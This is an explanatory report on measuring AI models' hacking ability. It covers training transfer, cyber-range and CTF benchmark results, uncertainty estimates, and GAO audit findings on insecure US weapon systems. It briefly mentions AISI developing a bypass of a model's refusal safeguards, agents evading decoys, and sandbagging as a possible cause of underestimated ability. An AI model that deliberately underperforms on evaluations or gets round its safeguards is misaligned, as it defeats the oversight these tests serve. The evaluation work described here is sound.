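If a model learns to hack by becoming good at programming, a developer can't prevent this just by leaving hacking out of its training, and any state that obtains a sufficiently good programming model also obtains one that can hack. If the skill depends on direct practice, it is more likely to be weak in the kinds of hacking the model hasn't practiced.

### How far training carries over

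How an AI system learns to hack is easier to study when researchers train a model directly on security tasks, because they know what it practised. They usually find that its skill carries over well to new examples of a familiar kind of problem, but less well to new kinds of problem.

Normann and colleagues tested their small model on programs, passwords and file locations that they had kept out of its training. It succeeded in all 100 runs on the ten scenarios whose general type of weakness it had practised. On the one type withheld from training, which involved containers (sealed-off environments for running programs), it succeeded in 2 runs out of 10. It identified the weakness every time but usually failed to complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B, a model nearly eight times larger that had received none of this training, succeeded in 10 out of 10. The researchers attribute this to the larger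 model having already learned more about containers in pretraining.

The results from code-breaking are similar. After training, the model of Muzsai and colleagues solved about 90% of unseen easy puzzles within eight tries. The paper gives the score before training as 10% in one place and 35% in another. On an outside set of contest problems, which covered areas such as web security as well as codes, the model's best score was 18%, a gain of around 10 points. This set was harder because most of its problems came with files that the agent could not handle well.

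Other papers report gains on tasks outside the training set, though mostly of a familiar sort:

- *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used just 486 recordings of successful runs and improved on strong comparison models by up to 9.9% on three sets of contest problems.
- *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used imagined runs and claims strong generalisation across more than 300 contest problems. Lbath and colleagues caution that skill at contest problems transfers poorly to real software.
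- Training on planted flaws in C and C++, two older programming languages, improved repair in that setting by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points. It also improved repair in three languages that the training data did not contain, by between 0.2 and 8.9 points on the stricter measure.
- *CyberFactory* (2026) offers an open recipe for training models on finding and repairing flaws, which should let other researchers run transfer tests of their own.

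An agent without broad pretraining can fail when only the network addresses change. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained several agents to steal data from a small simulated company network, then changed the addresses and left everything else the same. One agent that had learned mainly by trial and error won every game on the five networks it trained on, but none on the sixth, which had new addresses. A general language model with no training on the game won 95.1% of its games on the sixth network. But the simulation reduces hacking to five types of action, such as "scan network", and the language model chose from a list of valid moves, so the result is little evidence of whether it could carry them out on real machines.

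### From ordinary software to military systems

The best reason to expect the skill to carry over to military systems is that many of them share software with civilian ones. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and GAO reports that many weapon systems run commercial or open-source software. The ability has been demonstrated on civilian versions, but extending that result to a particular military system is an inference. Carlini and colleagues note that rebuilding the core of an operating system with different settings would probably break the details of their exploits. An attacker would then have to redo some of the work for the target's exact version, and it might be hard to find out which version that is.

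Hacking skills may also carry over to unfamiliar software because the same types of error recur. Carlini and colleagues argue that most human experts reuse known types of vulnerability and that the model does the same. The experiments on new examples of familiar weaknesses support this for Linux and contest problems. An AI would plausibly recognise the same mistakes in custom military code, but there seems to be no public test of this.

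Keeping a program's design secret gives the defender only limited protection. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found zero-days in closed-source programs, whose makers keep the human-readable code private. However, the testers had permission and had copies of the programs to examine for as long as they liked. We can't tell from public experiments how much an AI could do without a copy of the software.

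The nearest public evidence on rare hardware and unusual protocols comes from operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had failed to complete a cyber range (a simulated network for rehearsing an entire attack) that imitated such equipment. The model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A newer version has since completed every attack simulation from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency*. Anthropic's system card does not name the earlier tester, so these may not be the same simulations, but the newer result suggests that the earlier failure may not be a lasting limit. However, people have published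 much more about industrial equipment than about the data links of a particular air-defence network.

The greatest obstacle may be the lack of anything to practise on. Normann and colleagues' final model had made roughly 24,000 practice attempts by the time they selected it, and it could fail without consequence. It still mostly failed on types of weakness it had not practised, and the larger model seems to have done better because of knowledge from public text. An AI might have neither practice nor public text to draw on for a secret system. This argument extrapolates from small models on ordinary computers, and a stronger agent might learn an unfamiliar system by exploring it from the inside, as the language model did in the simulated company network. A state could also build a replica from captured equipment or stolen documents and let its AI practise there. There is only conjecture, at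 least in public, about how good the replica would need to be.

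## How is an AI's hacking ability measured, and how do current models score?

Testers measure an AI system's hacking ability by giving it tasks whose results they can check. The simplest are puzzles that isolate one skill, and the most realistic require the AI to find new flaws in software that people use every day. Simulated networks fall between the two and let the AI try an attack from start to finish. By December 2026, the strongest models could solve most of the puzzles and had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. However, no human defenders were watching that network, and there seems to be no comparable public test on a military one.

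Each score applies to a model in a particular setup. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget, and if it is poor, a capable model can look harmless.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a model must recover hidden text. A program can immediately check whether it has succeeded, so testers can repeat a task many times and compare models at fairly low cost.

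AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the advanced ones test skills such as working out what a program does without its original code, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time at that level.

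AISI then compared Mythos Preview, which scored 68.6%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The easier levels can no longer separate the best models, since GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the level just below expert.

A model that fails these puzzles is unlikely to manage a whole attack, so low scores used to be reassuring. High scores are harder to interpret because the player knows a solution exists and roughly where to look, while a real attacker may spend weeks on a system with no usable flaw. A puzzle also tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion needs dozens of steps, and an early mistake can ruin the later ones.

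*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found part of this gap in models available at the end of January 2026. The models solved puzzles of low and medium difficulty quickly, but consistently failed those that required a long plan. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely found a new approach after an error. Tests on simulated networks suggest that newer models are much better at this.

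### Reproducing known flaws

Other tests use real vulnerabilities that someone has already fixed. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of the flaw and the program's code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Testers can run that input on both versions of the program. If only the unfixed version crashes, the model has probably found the right flaw.

Triggering a crash is only a step toward a working exploit. ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets toward one. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. A model earns credit for several milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running code of its choice on the target.

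Partial credit can make a score misleading. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not reach the final milestone on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

That was in July 2026. A few months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's figures, notes that the model scored only 39% on a version of the test rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

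The difference is probably partly because models read about old flaws during training, though the new tasks may also be harder. Remembering old flaws is still useful to an attacker, because many organisations are slow to install fixes. The 100% may therefore fairly reflect the risk to neglected systems that run this software, while the 39% is a better guide to what the model could do with flaws that nobody has described.

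### The institute's first two ranges

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to explore, steal login details, move from one machine to the next and reach a protected database. AISI divides this attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

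In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. These averages are useful because a run that stops one step before the database counts as a failure, just like one that completes no steps.

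GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. AISI first reported that it finished in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. A developer can evidently improve a model's hacking ability without announcing a new model.

The second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and involves an industrial control system. At first neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could finish it. Both got stuck on the ordinary computers that lead to the control system, so AISI didn't conclude that the models were bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that a model can get through at least one simulated control system. Real control systems vary enormously, so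 success in one short scenario is weak evidence about the rest.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run it without a company watching for misuse or being able to withdraw access.

In the joint UK-US test, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models finished in 6 and 7 of 10. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

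Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that the ability to attack a weakly defended company network from start to finish is no longer limited to a few closed models. They also warn that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is quite uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The result on The Last Ones doesn't depend on that estimate. One success there shows that the model can carry out the attack, but not how often the attack would work.

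### AgentCyberRange

AISI's first two ranges give the model initial access, so they don't test whether it can break into the network. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a test from Fudan University, covers that stage too. In one set of tasks, AI agents try to break into 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, some genuine and some planted. In a separate set, the agents start with a foothold and try to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines.

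GPT-5.5, connected to OpenAI's programming tool Codex, did best among the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the break-in tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With more specific hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Not knowing where to look therefore explains a good part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 still failed two-thirds of the break-in tasks with the hints.

Some of the eight networks include antivirus software, decoy machines that exist only to catch intruders, or a simulated operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past these defences. They also fell for decoys, left signs that could alert defenders, and gave inconsistent results when the researchers repeated a task.

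The researchers have published the whole test, so others can check their results and test new models on it. But developers might then train future models on it, deliberately or not, which would make later scores harder to trust.

### Zero Energy

By late 2026, the first ranges had become too easy for the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

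Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The simulated company keeps its office, management and research systems separate, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and reserves one workstation for administrators. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

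Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an unrelated technical problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five-hour figure in many headlines is for the fastest run, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

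How the models worked may matter as much as the score. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges, and it is almost the opposite of the weak self-correction that the Shanghai researchers found at the start of the year.

However, a router setup error in the test let the models reach protected internal servers directly, when AISI had meant them to take over machines on the outside first. The models still had no passwords and had to defeat the defences inside, but Zero Energy can't show that they would have got in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

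Several other conditions favoured the attacker. One of the main Windows protections for stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards. Automated security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its warnings. But the models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up.

The comparison between models holds despite most of these objections. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a range that the two newer models solved every time, which is hard to explain without a large improvement in skill. The objections cast more doubt on the claim that these models could break into a well-protected organisation. Zero Energy is also smaller than most real networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. AISI thinks the lack of cloud services makes it unusual for a company network,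 although a closed military network might also lack them.

So far, AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models later.

### How much ten runs can show

AISI usually runs a model ten times on a range, which leaves a lot of room for luck. A common way to show the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, which gives the true success rates that fit reasonably well with the observed result. If a model succeeds in a share p of its n runs, the ends of the interval are

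(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The middle of the interval is then about 0.36 and each end is about 0.25 away, which gives a range from 11% to 60%.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
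| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap a good deal. If the versions were equally good and succeeded in 9 of their 20 combined runs, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, but the stronger evidence is that it also finished Cooling Tower, which the first version could not.

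These intervals cover only the random variation between repeated runs on one simulated network. They don't include the uncertainty about how the model would do on a different network, which is probably larger.

An attacker may need to succeed only once. If tries are independent and each has the same chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At Kimi K3's observed success rate of 10%, ten tries would give a 65% chance and 22 tries about 90%. If its true rate were 2%, the bottom of the interval, ten tries would give an 18% chance. A model with a 30% rate would have an 83% chance of succeeding within five tries.

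In practice, attempts are often not independent. A model that always breaks into three kinds of network and never into seven others also averages 30%, but repeating its attack on one of the seven would achieve nothing. Defenders may also notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out. The formula works best for attackers who can practise on a copy of the target, or who have many similar targets and don't care which one they break into.

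### Trials with people

All of these tests measure what an AI can do alone. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI than without it. Measuring it properly requires a trial in which researchers recruit people of similar skill, randomly give half of them access to the AI, set everyone the same hacking task and compare the results.

Such trials are slow and need many volunteers. Suppose that 12 of 30 people succeed without the AI and 18 of 30 succeed with it. The improvement is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +45 points, so the AI might have made things slightly worse. Narrowing the uncertainty to 10 points either way would take roughly 185 people in each group. Organising a trial that large could easily take longer than the few months in which a model remains one of the best.

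Testers therefore often use a substitute. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory treat an AI's own score on CTF puzzles as a measure of the help it could give a person. This is cheap, but the score can differ from the help a person actually gets. A novice might not recognise good advice or might interrupt an AI that would have done better alone, while an expert might correct a mistake that would have ended the run. AISI did not measure help to human attackers in its Zero Energy tests, although it thinks a person steering the models could have improved their results.

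Uplift matters most for small groups. For a state that already employs skilled hackers, what those hackers could do with the AI matters more, and a trial on students or office workers would not measure that.

### Finding new flaws in real software

The most realistic tests require an AI to find flaws that nobody knows about. They are also the hardest to score. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so evaluators can't tell what share of them the AI found.

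One way to measure hacking ability is to plant flaws in software and count how many the AI finds. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws automatically. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) in the August 2025 final and repaired 43 of them. The detection rate in the previous year's semifinal was 37%. However, planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the totals combine all seven teams' results.

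Another solution is to give the model a goal on a real product without knowing whether it is achievable. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, does this in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current commercial software and hardware. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was in a widely used database program and could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Irregular is informing the affected companies and has withheld the details.

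Irregular had sorted the challenges beforehand by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Below the elite level, the older model did about equally well at every difficulty, and the newer one did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Specialists evidently struggle to predict which challenges will be hard for an AI. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that a system is safe because an expert would struggle to attack it.

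The elite result is more reassuring. Irregular concludes that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI, however, says that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", and classes its hacking ability as "Critical", a level that triggers extra safeguards. Both statements can be true, because a well-protected system can still be an easier target than an elite challenge. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, even though some of its protections were off. Claims that a model can or can't beat a "hardened" system are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which defences were running.

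Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so outsiders can't fully check it. But Irregular reports limits as well as successes, and outsiders should be able to check the newly found flaws once the makers of the affected products have fixed and announced them.

Even a zero-day in real software is not a complete intrusion. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser component with the browser's sandbox switched off. It also attacked equipment that the testers controlled, with no owner trying to stop it.

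### Time horizons

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, so some researchers convert them into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. They measure length by how long a human expert would take, since an AI may work much faster or slower.

To calculate a horizon, researchers give a model tasks of many lengths and record its success rate on each. They then typically fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on short tasks towards 0% on long ones. One way to write it is

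P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, and h is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The steepness b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model then has a 50% chance on a one-hour task (its 50% horizon), an 80% chance on a 15-minute task (its 80% horizon) and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

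AISI emphasises the 80% horizon. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies to tasks like those in AISI's own set of narrow, self-contained exercises, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

To see how fast the ability is growing, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the leading models over time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Leaving out any one model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

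Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task, takes roughly five and a half doublings, or about 26 months at the faster rate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, which would make the jump somewhat smaller.

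Their exact horizons are unknown because the test had too few difficult tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit. The horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of success rates falls to 80%, and if the model never fails, the data cannot show where that is. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons.

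The human data in the comparison are weak too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks. The tasks are also self-contained, so a 12-hour horizon would not mean that a model can do any work that takes a hacker 12 hours, such as waiting quietly in a network or learning how a headquarters operates.

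AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend or a one-off jump. The results on Zero Energy later in the year make a one-off jump less likely, but AISI has too few ranges to calculate a doubling time.

### Errors in both directions

Limits on computing are the clearest reason to think that tests understate what models can do. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had applied the 2.5-million limit from its time-horizon tests, it would have stopped that run after about 3% of those tokens and recorded a failure. A government trying to get into a particular network could afford far more than $168.

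Testers may also use simpler tools than a determined attacker would, and they usually have only days or weeks with a new model. A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, although nothing in these results suggests it. AISI describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This seems right about the models' ability on that network, but less clearly so about real networks, because the misplaced starting point and the missing defenders made the attack easier.

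AISI tested the OpenAI models without the protections that normally make them refuse harmful requests, so the scores overstate the help an ordinary customer would get. But The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. A state with its own model would not need to bypass safeguards.

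The lack of defenders is the most serious reason that test scores can overstate a model's ability. Nobody was watching for attacks in The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC described attacks by the models then available as noisy and fairly easy to detect. Those models had completed more than half of a realistic simulated attack, at about £65 per full attempt, but none had finished it. They did worst on tasks for which they had seen little training data and on tasks that required managing several processes at once.

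A model that sets off alarms in a test may still be capable of a quiet attack, since the fastest approach may well be a loud one when alarms carry no penalty. Irregular's tests are more informative about stealth because some of them require the model to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time on those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, while scores on almost everything else improved. This is weak evidence, because the whole set contains just 22 short challenges and only some of them concern evasion. But it is consistent with the results on decoys and warning signs in the Fudan tests, and suggests that stealth may be improving more slowly than skill at breaking in.

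This matters less for a poorly monitored network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also says Zero Energy does not prove a model could evade a capable security team, or reliably break into any hardened organisation. The published scores probably understate what models can do on a neglected network that an attacker has already entered, but they may greatly overstate what models can do on a closely monitored one, and no public test of the newest models measures by how much.

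Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports Haigh's warning that defenders could detect attacks like those on Zero Energy but would have to react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that received an alarm in the evening and read it the next morning would have been too late.

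## How secure are networked weapons systems?

In the mid-2010s, testers who could reach the computers in a new American weapon could usually hack them, often with basic tools and without the crew noticing. Most of the public evidence comes from GAO's 2018 audit, which drew on the US Department of Defense's own test reports. The department has since tightened its rules and begun testing weapons earlier in their development. But it publishes little about the results, so outsiders have only a rough idea of how secure its weapons are now.

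### How the Pentagon tests a weapon

The department uses both cooperative and adversarial tests. In a cooperative test, the testers work openly with the people responsible for the weapon to find as many flaws as they can. In an adversarial test, a red team imitates an enemy and tries to stop the weapon from doing its job. The department's guidebook spreads this work over six phases, according to the summary in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

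Suppose the Navy is buying a new system to display radar reports on a ship. In the first phase of testing, the testers study its security requirements. In the second, they list the ways an attacker might get in, perhaps with a tabletop exercise in which specialists talk through an attack. In the third, they search for known flaws and work out how to deal with them while the developer can still change the design fairly cheaply. In the fourth, a red team attacks the system in a realistic setting.

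The last two phases repeat the cooperative search and the red-team attack during operational testing, which checks whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. A trained crew runs the system during the final attack, so the test also shows whether they notice that something is wrong and can keep the ship fighting.

A cooperative search gives the developer a list of repairs but may not show how much each flaw would matter in battle. A red team can show that, but only for the attack routes it tries.

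Since November 2020, the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) has required every acquisition programme to test its weapon's cybersecurity repeatedly during development. This requirement covers even early prototypes, according to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* by the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. A separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing and reports to Congress every year.

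### What the testers found

For its 2018 audit, GAO read reports on selected weapons that the department tested between 2012 and 2017, including at least one programme from each military service. It concluded that nearly all major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had "mission-critical" vulnerabilities, flaws serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission.

In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

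Most of this required little sophistication. GAO places the testers' methods between "nascent" and "moderate" on the Pentagon's scale of attackers, below "advanced". One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with the default password still set, which the testers could look up online. Parts of some systems shut down when testers merely scanned them, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan.

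The testers read data, disrupted service and gained the ability to feed operators false information. No crew obeyed a forged order in any of GAO's published examples.

Crews often failed to notice the attacks. One red team worked for several weeks without being detected. Another was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected. One weapon's alarm system detected the intruders, but the operators had stopped paying attention to its warning because it was always red. When a team forced a system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway.

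Even operators who knew about an attack could not always stop it. Intruders easily got around one crew's attempt to block them. Another crew needed outside help to restore its system.

These results make the noisiness of AI hackers seem less important, because several crews in GAO's audit would probably have missed a noisy AI too. But those tests are about a decade old, and today's crews may be more alert.

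Programme offices already knew about some of the flaws, which may be the most troubling finding. One red team found that the office had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but that it had not been put in place because of a contractor's error. Another team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier testers had reported.

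The test office's annual reports support the same conclusion. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* covers the report for fiscal year 2013, which counted 400 vulnerabilities in 33 systems, or about 12 each. Testers could have found roughly 90% of them during development. Four years later, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report*, some network defences had improved but the department still had trouble installing software fixes. These reports are not fully independent of GAO's audit, which drew on tests from the same years and on the office's conclusions.

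### Why the weapons were weak

For years, the US Department of Defense focused much more on protecting its networks and office systems, such as accounting, than on protecting the computers inside weapons. People had warned about the danger since at least the early 1990s. In 1996, GAO reported that attackers had already seized control of entire defence systems, some of which supported weapons. Yet officials and outside experts told GAO that until around 2014, the department put little emphasis on security when buying weapons.

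This neglect began before engineers designed a weapon. When the department buys a weapon, it sets a few essential requirements, such as how far a missile must fly, and engineers design to meet them. Until a few years before the audit, the department did not have to include surviving a cyber attack among them. Some programme offices then tried to avoid security tests, arguing that they should not be judged against a requirement they had never received.

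GAO concluded that the department probably has "an entire generation of systems" whose designers did not adequately consider security. Adding protection later costs more and works less well. The Air Force's E-7A, which detects and tracks other aircraft and helps direct air battles, is a recent example. According to GAO, the programme needed extra security engineering that its original cost estimate had left out, and its software costs rose partly because of such changes.

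Designers were also connecting weapons to more and more systems, and each exchange of information is a possible way in for an attacker. Experts and testers said that programme offices had generally not understood all the ways information entered and left their systems, although several programme officials told GAO that their weapons were safer than other computers because they typically had no direct connection to the internet. A newer, better-protected weapon could also be at risk from an older one that it connected to or relied on.

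Weak passwords are harder to excuse than design flaws. Engineers may need years to redesign a weapon's internal network, but anyone with the right permissions can change a default password in minutes. Such failures suggest that the problem was partly a lack of attention and discipline. A simple automated tool could also find them, so a very capable AI would have little advantage over an ordinary one in this task.

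Slow software updates are a more understandable weakness, because a faulty update to a missile could be catastrophic. One programme was supposed to install fixes within 21 days of their release, although fully testing a fix could take months. Some weapons can receive updates only at particular places, and they operate with known flaws until they return there. AI could make these delays more dangerous if it helps attackers turn known flaws into working exploits faster.

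Many weapons also contain industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines or fire suppression. Manufacturers originally designed many of these systems without security controls because they were meant for places where every user could be trusted. Defence officials told GAO that a programme office might not know which industrial control systems its weapon contained.

The department also struggled to keep people who could fix these problems. A weapons security specialist has to understand hacking, the department's purchasing rules and the particular radar or aircraft. Test officials said that experienced staff tended to leave for private companies. A 2014 RAND study found that the best could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year there.

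Secrecy made the shortage worse. The department typically classifies flaws in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher, because a list of them would help an enemy. But designers who never hear about a flaw in one weapon may repeat it in another. Officials on one heavily connected programme said that their system was only as secure as its weakest link, and that they were not allowed to know the flaws in the systems it connected to.

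### Were the tests fair?

Some officials in charge of the weapons thought the tests were unrealistic because testers sometimes asked the programme office for design details and received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers have more time and money than testers, so the extra help makes up for some of the difference.

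Inside knowledge makes the one-hour break-in a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need, but that knowledge did not create the flaw. How much the objection matters depends on the attacker. A state could spend years collecting design documents, and GAO cites past espionage against defence contractors. An AI acting alone, or a small group using one, would find it much harder to get the same knowledge.

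The testers' starting position matters more for the question of AI. In one assessment, the weapon satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but did not stop "insiders", who have permission to use the system, or "near-siders", who have no permission but can physically reach part of it. GAO's example of the second group is someone touring a Navy ship. An AI working only over a network would have needed a human helper to get in either way. GAO doesn't say how many other weapons would have done as well against remote attackers.

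The speed of the attacks is not very important. One test official objected that a determined enemy could spend months or years on a system, so it hardly matters whether a password takes hours or days to break. GAO agreed that breaking a password in nine seconds did not measure overall security, and used the example to show how easily the testers got in. By the official's argument, a weapon that resisted for a few days is also less impressive.

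GAO did not name the weapons. It also warned that each example came from a single weapon, that it had not chosen its nine programme offices to represent all programmes, and that the developers might have fixed a flaw before the weapon entered service. These caveats seriously limit what anyone can infer about a particular aircraft or ship today. GAO gave no figure for "nearly all", so readers cannot calculate what share of weapons were vulnerable or how badly. However, one developer left 19 out of 20 flaws uncorrected, which makes it harder to assume that developers fixed the flaws in time.

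Secondary accounts can also overstate the findings. GAO reported that scans had shut down parts of some systems, but Swire (2018) writes in *Summary*, an otherwise careful account for the legal website Lawfare, that testers crashed "the entire system" with a scan. Swire also describes one team as both going undetected for weeks and being deliberately noisy, which GAO describes separately.

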